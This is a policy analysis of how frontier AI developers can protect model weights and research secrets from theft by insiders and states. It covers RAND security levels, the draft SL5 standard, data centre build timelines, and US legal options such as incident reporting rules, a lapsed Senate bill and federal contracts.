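Anthropic's description of its own security is the most useful evidence. Its ASL-3 standard falls short of RAND's SL3 on insiders because it doesn't aim to protect against sophisticated ones, while SL3 covers insiders as well placed as a senior member of the research team. Anthropic's standard may match or exceed SL3 in other respects. SL3 also requires any supplier whose software could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. The startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, which suggests that this requirement is hard to meet.

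People who follow the field closely have raised concerns about AI companies' security. In an undated talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team praised the people working on the problem but said that the companies were "not yet there". The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) likewise argues that the companies' security has not kept up with what their models can do.

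No developer is likely to have reached SL4, which Google DeepMind's 2025 framework reserved for models that could automate AI research.

An official could learn more by asking a developer how many people can copy the weights of its best model, how many can run their own code on them, and whether it caps outgoing data and at what boundary. If hundreds of people can copy the weights, the developer is not at SL3, regardless of its policy.

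### The standards that are filling the gap

RAND built its levels partly on older standards. SL3 includes the controls in NIST SP 800-171, which apply to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 adds the controls in FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the federal cloud security programme.

These standards have gaps when it comes to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. The think tank considers the standards sound for the purposes they were written for, but identifies several problems in this setting:

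- Conventional defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data centre. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between the chips, in volumes too great for the usual inspection tools.
- During a long training run, the developer regularly saves checkpoints so that it can recover from a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and the standards do not protect it well enough.
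- Administrators manage the machines through a separate control network. An intruder there could take over much of the cluster.
- Few companies make the specialised hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security.
- Stopping a training run to investigate an alarm wastes expensive computing time, which makes staff reluctant to do it.
- Outside classified sites, the standards rarely deal with signals that leak from equipment and that a capable state might intercept.

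The think tank recommends an overlay, a set of additions that adapts an existing standard to a particular setting. The overlay would start from the strictest set of controls in NIST SP 800-53, the main federal catalogue. Adapting the catalogue would probably be quicker than writing a new standard, and auditors already know it.

In July 2026, NIST published a draft of its own guidance, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. In it, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and describe the threats to each. They recommend close monitoring of the gateway that receives customers' requests, confidential computing, constant checks on every user and device, and human approval for critical actions. They also mention limits on data entering and leaving some high-security sites.

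The draft is voluntary and sets no graded levels, so a developer could not use it to show that it had reached SL3 or SL4. It covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to separate work. This is a large omission for anyone worried about theft, since insiders were one of the few threats that RAND's experts broadly agreed on. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centre security lacks established standards. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that the final version could still become binding through government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

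RAND is also turning its third level into a standard. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop includes a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" by Jair Aguirre of RAND. RAND does not appear to have published the text, so legislators cannot yet refer to it in a rule. The agenda also includes a talk on an overlay for SL5, a level whose slowest measures take years to prepare.

### Named controls or stated outcomes

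A rule can list the measures a developer must take, or it can state which attackers the developer must withstand and leave the methods to its engineers. RAND warned that companies can follow a framework that is too flexible and remain insecure, but that if it is too prescriptive, they may concentrate on the list and neglect their own weaknesses.

Named controls are easier to check, but they go out of date. RAND's 2024 list for SL3 gives a developer two days to install critical updates on staff devices and seven days on customer-facing systems. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If that is right, a developer could meet the seven-day deadline and still leave its customer-facing systems exposed for most of a week.

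A fixed list of required controls can also favour poor designs. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation by Comer and Young (2026), security practitioners concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre had "limited upside". The alternative was a custom site with fixed software, no networking and very few people. A rule written around today's data centres might require controls that such a site would not need.

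Stated outcomes avoid these problems and are already in use. The *Safety Security Framework*, for example, requires measures that meet "at least" RAND's SL3 goal before development or deployment goes ahead. But a developer can easily say it meets the goal. The absence of a known theft is little proof that it does, and realistic tests are expensive. On RAND's budgets, imitating an SL3 attack could cost up to $1 million, an SL4 attack up to $10 million, and an SL5 attack up to $1 billion, which nobody is going to spend on a test. Even with enough money, a private testing team would lack a state's legal powers and secret tools.

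It would probably work best for the law to state the outcome and for a regulator to keep a short list of minimum controls that it updates regularly. The list should start with measures whose value does not depend on a particular design, such as keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access, requiring approval by two people and using interfaces that do not expose the weights. A developer could use a different method if it showed that the method was at least as strong. This would leave room for better designs without letting a company define security for itself.

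### Matching the level to the model

The simplest rule would require the same level of security from every frontier developer. It would avoid arguments about how dangerous each model is, but the level would probably be too low for the most dangerous models or needlessly high for the others.

Security requirements that rise with a model's capabilities, as they do in several developers' own frameworks, put the strongest protection where a theft would do the most harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists capability thresholds and security for model weights among the common elements of 12 companies' policies, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

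A developer can test a model fully only after training it, but a thief can steal a checkpoint earlier, so security that is strengthened only after the tests may come too late. A rule should therefore set the required level of security before training begins, based on the abilities the developer expects, and let the developer lower it if tests show that the model is less dangerous than expected. RAND similarly suggested that security measures might apply by default to risky models that nobody has assessed yet.

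The level of security required for a closed model should also fall once an open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities is available. Developers could then move staff and equipment to protecting newer models. But they should have to show that the open model matches the closed one on the dangerous tasks, not just on general benchmarks.

A reasonable starting point would be SL3 for all frontier models and SL4 for those that could seriously help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or automated AI research. SL3 is worth requiring even though it would not reliably stop a state, because SL4 builds on it and insiders threaten every developer. The case for SL5 is strongest for models that could automate AI research.

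### Whether to cover know-how

Everything so far concerns the weights, but the proven theft at Google and the reported intrusion at OpenAI involved know-how. Know-how can be worth more than a finished model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

A study that consulted 20 experts identified 44 routes for stealing secrets, most of them carried over from RAND's work on model weights. The six new ones are former employees, conversations that coax secrets out of staff, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, looking over somebody's shoulder, and corrupting training data so that a model leaks secrets. The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning spying through people. Even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such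 as exposed passwords and badly managed staff departures. An internal AI assistant that can read the whole codebase may also reveal one team's secrets to another.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels for insights, in addition to the protection of the weights. A developer can choose a different level for each, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets among groups so that no single person knows them all.

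The first two levels are close to normal good practice, with encrypted devices, research shared only with the teams that need it, and proper procedures when staff leave. At the third, the developer draws up formal lists of who may see what, bans personal devices from AI research and uses software to watch for suspicious behaviour. It also controls copying and pasting, which might have stopped Linwei Ding from moving Google's files into Apple Notes.

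The top two levels would change researchers' lives. The fourth includes shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships and a review of publications. The fifth bans remote work on the protected insights, requires security clearances or an equivalent, and may include living quarters on site. Experts with an intelligence background mostly thought advanced physical protection was essential for defending against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted it was worth the cost.

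The case for requiring these top levels by law is much weaker for insights than for weights. Someone who steals an insight still needs the means to train a model, and some insights lose their value within weeks. Regulators would also have to decide which ideas to protect, a question that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately leave to the developers. Some of the most important insights are simple enough to reveal in a casual conversation, and researchers need to discuss their ideas to improve them.

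A rule could sensibly require the first two levels and the third level's defences against insiders, since these would also help protect the weights. The stricter measures make more sense for a few specific secrets, with the government's help, than for a whole company. If restrictions were too broad, some researchers would probably leave for less restrictive employers, perhaps abroad, and take their knowledge with them.

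## Deciding when the security has to be built

A developer can change who has access to a model's weights within a day, but it cannot add new circuits to chips it has already bought. Much of what SL4 and SL5 add to the lower levels is buildings, hardware and vetted staff, which take years to prepare. If a rule required these only once a dangerous model existed, the model could stay exposed for years.

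Supporters of security-first development want the protection in place before the model that needs it. Their argument is strong for the measures that take longest to build, but it doesn't justify building every data centre to SL5 now.

### The argument and its premises

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had warned its board about espionage, argued that work on security had to start immediately. He thought developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within three or four years. He expected that protecting its weights from states would require new hardware and very different data centres, which engineers would need several attempts to get right. If they started too late, the United States would eventually have to choose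 between pressing on with a model that China could steal and waiting for the security while its lead shrank.

Aschenbrenner set an earlier deadline for protecting algorithmic insights. He conceded that the theft of GPT-4's weights would not matter much, but developers were already working out the methods behind much stronger models. He predicted that these developers would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in 2026, and there is not enough public evidence to tell whether he was right. China's best open-weight models are only months behind the closed frontier, which fits his prediction, but distillation or good independent research could also explain the small gap.

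Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gave a different reason in *Why Security Comes First* (January 2025), arguing that other safeguards depend on security. A government cannot regulate a model if it doesn't know who has copies, and a developer cannot keep a model under control if intruders can tamper with its training data. He also expected AI to speed up safety research more than it speeds up construction. A reasonably safe model could help train a safer successor, while secure chips and data centres would take longer to build than the time between model generations.

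In August 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposed a programme based on this argument. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's report about model weights, wanted the government to spend two to three years developing the tools for SL5, without necessarily using all of them. The plan begins with a feasibility study that would also examine how far existing sites could be converted. Small pilot sites would follow, and then full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars, which the government would own and run with private partners.

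All three versions assume that nobody can take back a model once it has been copied, that secure buildings and chips take years to produce, and that dangerous abilities may arrive before they are ready. The assumption about copying is the most likely to hold, although a theft does less damage once an equivalent open-weight model is available.

The claim about lead times is well supported by expert opinion, but no finished SL5 site exists to test it against. Brundage himself hoped the experts were too pessimistic, as experts were in 2020 when they expected COVID vaccines to take many years.

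The date when dangerous abilities will arrive is the least certain of the three, but the case for starting now doesn't depend on a confident forecast. If a secure site takes three years to build and there is a one in three chance that a model with these abilities will arrive sooner, a developer that starts today has a one in three chance of being late, and waiting for a clearer forecast raises that chance.

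### What the SL5 standard covers

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, began work in March 2025 and is trying to give developers the option that Nevo described. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. In March 2026 it published a first draft of Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

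The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in its web edition, counts 43 controls in 10 families:

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | A hardware limit on data leaving the machines that hold the weights |
| Supply chain | 9 | Physical inspection of critical parts |
| Buying systems and services | 5 | Security features written into chip contracts |
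| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that run only signed code |
| Access control | 4 | Two people to approve operations on the weights |
| Physical protection | 3 | Double-door entrances that admit one person at a time |
| Personnel security | 3 | Background checks that get stricter with access |
| Configuration management | 1 | A list of permitted software, with everything else blocked |
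| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity to each other |
| Programme management | 1 | A team that looks for insider threats |

In addition to these 43, Thiergart and colleagues include rules for constructing the building, because the NIST catalogue has no direct equivalent. They take these rules from the US intelligence agencies' specifications for rooms that hold secret material.

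The design has two layers. Research and training take place on a network that can link several sites but has no outside connection. That network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can handle the most sensitive weights directly. Each enclave must fit in one building and have no direct network connection to another enclave. If a developer needs to move more data out of an enclave than the hardware limit allows, its staff must carry the data on encrypted drives.

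This could prevent a developer from training one model across several sites, since the machines would normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one delivery of drives a day, but they call the idea speculative.

The SL5 draft covers facilities, hardware and staff first because a developer cannot add these on short notice. It leaves many ordinary controls that SL5 also needs to later versions, so a developer could adopt all 43 controls in the draft and still fall short of SL5.

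The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Activating it could include moving the weights into an enclave, closing outside connections and removing most staff's access. Six months would be enough only if the building, the chips and the vetted people were already in place.

### Protection may arrive after the models

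The Task Force's main use for SL5 is a developer close to automating AI research. The companies' own forecasts put that point at about the same time as the security target or earlier:

| Event | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's systems could plausibly automate or greatly speed up top research | Early 2027 |
| AI builds its successor without human help, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | As early as 2027 or 2028 |
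| OpenAI has automated AI researchers | By 2028 |
| Developers have the option of SL5 | 2028 or 2029 |

If Anthropic's earliest date is right, a model that needs SL5 protection could exist for one to almost three years before that protection is available. The companies have commercial reasons to sound close to a breakthrough, so their dates may be too early. But a company that gives these dates to investors and the public can hardly justify using later ones to plan its security.

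The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably come after AI has automated AI research. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart (2025) said that the work had to happen within one to two years and was "probably about three years late". The 2028 or 2029 target falls after that deadline.

Developers also still have much of this security to build. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's account of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The ratings also come from two unnamed people. But in its August risk report, Anthropic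 itself acknowledged the gaps in its safeguards against insiders and states, and said that no frontier developer had closed them.

A developer's published promise to reach a higher security level provides little assurance unless the developer has started building that security. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* found no details in Google DeepMind's framework that would make its plans for SL4 credible.

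Well before AI automates research, states may also want what developers hold. Faisal reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. If the warning is right, companies that may not have reached SL3 are already keeping secrets that any intelligence agency would want.

A developer can also close the gap by delaying the model. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's essay series, faults him for not taking a pause seriously enough. Developers can change their schedules. According to a headline listed with EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), Anthropic is delaying its next frontier training run until at least January 2027. A delay of weeks or months would help a developer finish software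 work or vet more staff, but it is far too short to construct a new building.

### A timeline for one data centre

Suppose a developer wants to open a site in early 2029 that could operate at SL5. The dates below are invented, but the order is realistic.

| Date | Stage | What becomes hard to change | What a later change would involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | The chip company finishes its design | Protected storage for keys, memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted links between chips | Waiting for a later generation and replacing the chips |
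| Mid-2027 | The developer chooses a site and designs the building | Whether the enclave fits in one building, and the room for fences and separate zones | Moving the work to another site |
| Early 2028 | Construction | Unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, radio shielding, filtered power | Emptying the halls and rebuilding them |
| Mid-2028 | Chip and equipment purchases | Shielded racks, and the right to test chips before accepting them | Buying new equipment or renegotiating contracts |
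| Late 2028 | Hiring and vetting | Which staff may enter without an escort | Months of checks |
| Early 2029 | Opening | Very little, since software and permissions can still change | Days to months |

Chip designers make the earliest decision, because they have to include security features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. A developer that first asks for these features when it orders its chips is too late for that generation. Current products fall short of SL5. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and chip companies generally don't promise that their products will resist physical attacks.

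Shielding against the radio signals that leak from computers is difficult to add later because it has to surround the room completely, and every pipe, cable and air duct is a possible gap. Thiergart and colleagues also require shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. A developer could put such racks in an existing hall as a partial fix, but the draft requires both the racks and the shielded room.

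IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, concludes that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some features can't be added later. This matters more during a building boom. US operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and they plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on AI data centres. Unless plans change, their customers will still be using data centres built to today's designs when the forecast models arrive.

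A developer would not have to convert all of its sites. It could keep its most dangerous model in one secure building and use ordinary data centres for the rest. IFP's proposed pilot sites could host a model whose dangers its developer discovered only after training. But these sites could not train models from scratch, so a spy could already have copied the weights at the site where the model was trained.

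### Paying for a threat that may not come

A Lawfare critique of Aschenbrenner warns that belief in imminent superintelligence can justify almost any measure, including nationalising developers, restricting foreign researchers and banning large models. These measures could stifle the research and cooperation needed to make AI safe. If the danger is further away, policymakers have time to prepare more carefully.

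This is a good argument against emergency powers but a weaker one against shielding a new building, and it applies most to personnel rules. Thiergart said in her talk that developers depend heavily on technical staff who are not US citizens and that government clearances are too slow for the industry. The draft standard leaves open how to screen these employees fairly.

The financial risk depends on how much more the security features cost if they are added later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SL5 features add $1 billion to the cost of a new site and $3 billion to that of a finished one. Building them in immediately is cheaper on average if the chance of needing them is above one in three. If waiting would also expose the public to an expected $2 billion of harm during the rebuild, the threshold falls to one in five. If the later work cost only $1.5 billion and the public faced no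 such harm, the threshold would be two in three.

An official can therefore be confident in requiring cheap features that are very hard to add later, such as a layout that keeps the enclave in one building. Before requiring expensive features that a developer could install later, the official needs a stronger forecast that they will be necessary. IFP says that creating the option does not in itself slow AI progress, which is plausible for research and pilot projects. A rule that made every new data centre wait for special construction or chips would be more likely to slow progress.

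The option also has running costs. The most trusted staff need fresh background checks every 13 months under the draft, and each new generation of chips needs the same security features. A site that was ready in 2029 could no longer be ready by 2031 if nobody paid for these checks and features.

### Choosing the wrong design too early

The first version of a standard is likely to contain mistakes, and a building based on it will keep them for decades. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough, whether encryption can protect a long link between sites from the best state hackers, or whether suitable chips will be available in time. They also haven't set the data limit for an enclave or decided whether the enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

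Recent events show how a security design could become outdated. The draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites. After the NSA's warning, eight technology companies urged organisations to move to newer forms of cryptography as soon as possible. A developer that had already bought these devices might have to replace them.

The most basic uncertainty is whether a model can serve customers at SL5, which Thiergart called an open question in 2025. The highly secure sites that RAND considers feasible today are for much narrower uses than a popular chatbot. If SL5 suits only internal research and some government work, the country needs only a few such sites, and requiring SL5 at every commercial data centre would waste a great deal of money.

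These doubts are a reason to prefer pilot sites, as IFP proposed, over a compulsory design. They don't justify waiting, because the open questions about links, limits and staff are hard to answer without testing designs in a real building.

### Whether software would help sooner

Some of the most useful improvements need no construction. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The reported incident involved use of the model, so a shielded building would have made no difference, but better control of contractors' accounts might have stopped it.

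Aschenbrenner agreed that some gains were easy. He thought developers could resist ordinary economic espionage by copying secretive trading firms, which keep valuable ideas from competitors even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. Simple physical measures are also quick to introduce. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* include guards, biometric entry and 90 days of access records, all of which an operator could add to a working site.

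Software can only partly make up for insecure hardware. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* describes a ranking of ten risks by the company Lava Labs. The five most severe, including tampered firmware and poorly protected links between chips, sit below the operating system. They are hard to detect and can affect an entire cluster. Software can sometimes compensate, for example by letting chips run only combined operations that engineers have checked for leaks, but this makes the system more complicated to build.

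If AI models become very good at finding and fixing flaws in code, developers will be able to leave software improvements until late and still make them quickly. AI would speed up concrete construction, shielding and chip manufacturing much less, which would strengthen the case for starting on those first.

Software security and construction compete for money and managers' attention, but different people do much of the work. An architect who plans a shielded hall would not otherwise be securing contractors' accounts. A developer with a small security team should still fix its ordinary weaknesses first, as Anthropic did when it postponed its work on extreme security.

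### Setting deadlines by lead time

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that security duties become stricter as models become more capable, with intelligence agencies helping at the highest levels. IAPS wants a data centre standard that begins with current best practice and later adds defences against states. Both approaches avoid imposing SL5 on today's models. But if each duty begins only when a model reaches the relevant capability, measures that take a long time to build will not be ready when they are needed.

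A better rule would give each measure a deadline based on how long it takes. Developers could have months to meet the software and staffing requirements of SL3. The rule could require a developer, before it starts building a large site for frontier training, to show how the site would reach SL4 or SL5 and to include the features it could not reasonably add later. The government could pay for pilot sites and press chip companies for security features that developers have little power to demand. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat this security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision.

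The rule would also need a condition on training. A developer that expected its next model to automate AI research would need a suitable site ready before training began. If the site was not ready in time, the developer could postpone the run or train a less capable model.

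## Choosing the legal route and the developers covered in the United States

Designating frontier AI as critical infrastructure would require very little of developers. At most, it would help bring them under a federal rule on reporting cyber incidents, which the White House was still reviewing in November 2026. Congress would have to pass a law to make every frontier developer protect its models. The government could also write security terms into its contracts, but those would bind only the companies that sell to it. Either way, the drafters have to decide which developers to cover, and every simple threshold misclassifies some of them.

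### What designation would add

Under designation, developers are offered help, such as incident response and threat intelligence, which they could turn down. CyberScoop also lists access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a federal programme that provides tools for monitoring networks.

Security standards need a separate legal basis because no agency has the kind of power over frontier developers that the Transportation Security Administration has over pipelines, and adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors would not create that power.

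The nearest thing to an obligation would come from CIRCIA, the 2022 act on incident reporting. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposes a rule to implement it. A covered organisation would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA could compel an organisation it suspected of failing to report to hand over information, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. CISA estimated that the rule might cover 316,000 organisations by 2033.

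CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish the rule. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the White House was still reviewing it. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The final text is not public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 note by the law firm Wiley, lists which organisations and incidents the rule covers among the points companies could still try to influence.

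### Whether a developer would have to report stolen weights

The proposed rule would cover any organisation in a critical infrastructure sector that is too big to count as a small business. The size limit depends on the industry and uses either staff numbers or revenue, as King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* explains. The rule would also cover some smaller organisations that meet criteria specific to their sector. A large frontier developer would probably have to report as a member of the information technology sector, without a new designation.

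That could change in the final version. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), the size test was one of the most disputed parts of the proposal because many companies had expected CISA to cover only those that met further criteria. If CISA has narrowed the definition, designation might determine whether a frontier developer has to report at all.

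The proposed wording fits the theft of weights much better than the statutory definition of critical infrastructure does, because it covers copying as well as disruption. A cyber incident includes anything that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality of information on a computer system. The organisation has to report the incident if it is substantial, and one of the tests, according to the law firm ZwillGen, is a "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability".

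The table applies this wording to the kinds of theft that AI developers have faced or fear. The answers are an interpretation of the proposal, and CISA has not ruled on any of them.

| Event | Would the developer have to report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker copies the weights of its best model | Almost certainly | It is hard to think of a more substantial loss of confidentiality for such a company |
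| An employee copies secret files, as Linwei Ding did at Google | Probably | He was allowed to read the files but not to take them |
| A hacker reads an internal staff forum, as at OpenAI in 2023 | Unclear | The developer would have to judge whether the loss was substantial |
| Somebody hides a recorder in a meeting room | Probably not | A spoken conversation is not information on a computer system |
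| A competitor distils the model through its public service | Probably not | The service is meant to give customers answers |
| A spy copies the weights and nobody notices | No | The 72 hours start only when the developer believes something has happened |

A reporting duty would still be worth having. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 intruder. If CIRCIA applied to such an intrusion, CISA would hear of it within days and could warn other developers. But a developer with poor security could comply fully without improving it, as long as it reported each theft on time.

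Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but more than four years later companies still had no duty to report under it. A security law that left everything to a later rule could easily take as long, and the models it was meant to protect might be obsolete by then. Congress could avoid some of the delay by writing a few basic duties into the law itself, with a start date.

### Adding one company through ANCHOR-CI

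ANCHOR-CI, the council system that CISA set up in July 2026, offers a quicker way to bring a developer into the critical infrastructure system. It uses a power Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security to create advisory committees outside the usual open-meeting rules, so companies and officials can meet in private and at short notice. A former CISA official points out in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that their records are still subject to freedom of information requests.

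There are four kinds of council. Sector councils continue the old councils for each of the 16 sectors, and cross-sector councils deal with threats that several sectors share. Industry councils are for businesses that don't fit into a single sector, and regional councils work with state and local governments. The arrangement runs for at least two years.

Matt Hayden described the director as having the power to add individual companies to existing sectors, which sounds like designation by name. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, who used to lead CISA's chemical security office, describes a narrower power over who attends council meetings. She writes that CISA approves the councils, their leaders and their members, and that the director can appoint more participants. Nothing in her account suggests that joining a council makes a company's assets critical infrastructure in law or gives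 the company any security duty.

CISA's director could still use it to put OpenAI and Anthropic on the information technology council, or to create an industry council for frontier developers, without waiting for the President to add a seventeenth sector. Murray names data centre operators and advanced technology firms among the businesses that have not fitted clearly into any sector. The developers could use either council to warn each other about intruders and networks of fraudulent accounts, although private meetings would not by themselves settle their doubts about antitrust law.

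Companies may be less frank on these councils than on the old ones, which mostly chose their own members. CISA's director can now both appoint and remove members. The founding notice also leaves ethics rules, membership lists and record keeping to later documents, so a developer asked to join today would not know all the terms. A company that may face regulation has reason to be careful about describing its weaknesses to an agency before the forum's rules are finished.

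### RAND's four models

If designation and council membership create no duty to protect weights, the choice is among other legal routes. Mitch and colleagues compared four in their 2025 RAND report, after studying seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care:

- **Standards set by statute.** Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, including protection against foreign states. A new institute in the Department of Commerce would enforce them.
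- **Authorisation for federal use.** A developer would need approval before selling to federal agencies. The General Services Administration would run the scheme as an extension of FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme.
- **Industry certification.** Developers would form a consortium, agree on standards and list the companies that pass in a public register.
- **Voluntary cooperation.** Developers would regulate themselves, while the government offered intelligence, help with standards and access to its own security testers and staff vetting.

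RAND rated each on three measures. In the last column "low" means that the burden on industry is heavy.

| Model | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping the burden down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by statute | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

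These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the top line assumes the government does its part well. Mitch and colleagues found that regimes did worse when their leadership, standards, checks or enforcement were weak. A statute whose regulator could not hire security engineers would deserve a "high" rating only for burden.

In the table, certification scores higher than voluntary cooperation on security and the same on burden. The burden scores don't reflect that certified developers would have to pay for audits, which voluntary cooperation doesn't require. Certification would let customers tell which developers are well protected, which they can't do now, but a developer that expected to fail could choose not to apply.

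Mitch and colleagues think that a government-led regime may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and that lighter arrangements make sense if the risk is more modest. The choice also depends on who is likely to attempt a theft. Certification might be enough at SL3, because developers already want to keep out criminals and competitors. A voluntary scheme is least likely to work against spy agencies, because companies have the least interest of their own in guarding against them, so a statute is the best route for SL4 and above.

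### What a statute could look like

Five senators from both parties, led by Mitt Romney, introduced a bill of this kind, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), on 19 December 2024. It lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

Section 7 required CISA's director to develop or identify cybersecurity standards "to safeguard artificial intelligence model weights and other sensitive information", working with the NSA, NIST and a new AI safety office in the Department of Commerce. The "other sensitive information" could have included algorithmic insights. The standards would have bound developers only through Section 8, which said that developers "shall implement" them and report on how they had done so, with daily fines for those that did not.

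The security part of the bill was short, and it left several gaps:

- It did not say which attackers the standards should stop. CISA could have chosen anything from SL2 to SL5.
- It gave CISA no deadline, although it gave the new office one year for most of its other work.
- It covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". A developer could have argued that an unreleased model was outside the law.
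- It put the duty on developers and not on the cloud companies that hold copies of their weights. Cloud companies had to check the identity of foreign customers, but Section 7 did not apply to them.
- It counted anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular job, and thousands of small businesses do it with open-weight models.

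A new draft could easily fix all of these. The rest of the bill would be harder to revive because it let the government review new models for up to 90 days and block their release. A legislator who wanted only the security duty could propose Sections 7 and 8 alone and defer the dispute over releases.

By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a comparable duty. The bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April deals with foreign companies that copy American models, not with developers' own security. A new bill would create a comparable duty only if it included a clause with the same effect as Section 8. A bill that requires an agency to write standards but requires nobody to follow them is a voluntary measure.

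### Using federal contracts

The government can impose conditions on its suppliers without a new law for the whole industry. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that new contract rules were close to completion in October 2026. The rules will require contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information to meet NIST security standards and report breaches within 72 hours.

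A frontier developer with federal customers might fall under these rules, but they protect the government's information and would not protect the developer's own weights unless the contract required it. RAND's authorisation scheme would have the same problem. A developer could build a well-defended system for its federal customers and keep other copies of the same model in an ordinary data centre, which a thief would target first. The contract would have to cover every copy of the weights, including those used for research and for private customers.

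The government's bargaining power is also limited, because a developer that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers could give up federal work if the terms were too expensive. RAND expects this to limit the requirements. Contracts are probably still the best route for an administration that wants results soon and cannot get a bill through Congress. They would also let officials test a standard before making it compulsory.

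### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump has chosen voluntary cooperation. His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Security*, told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on would qualify, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

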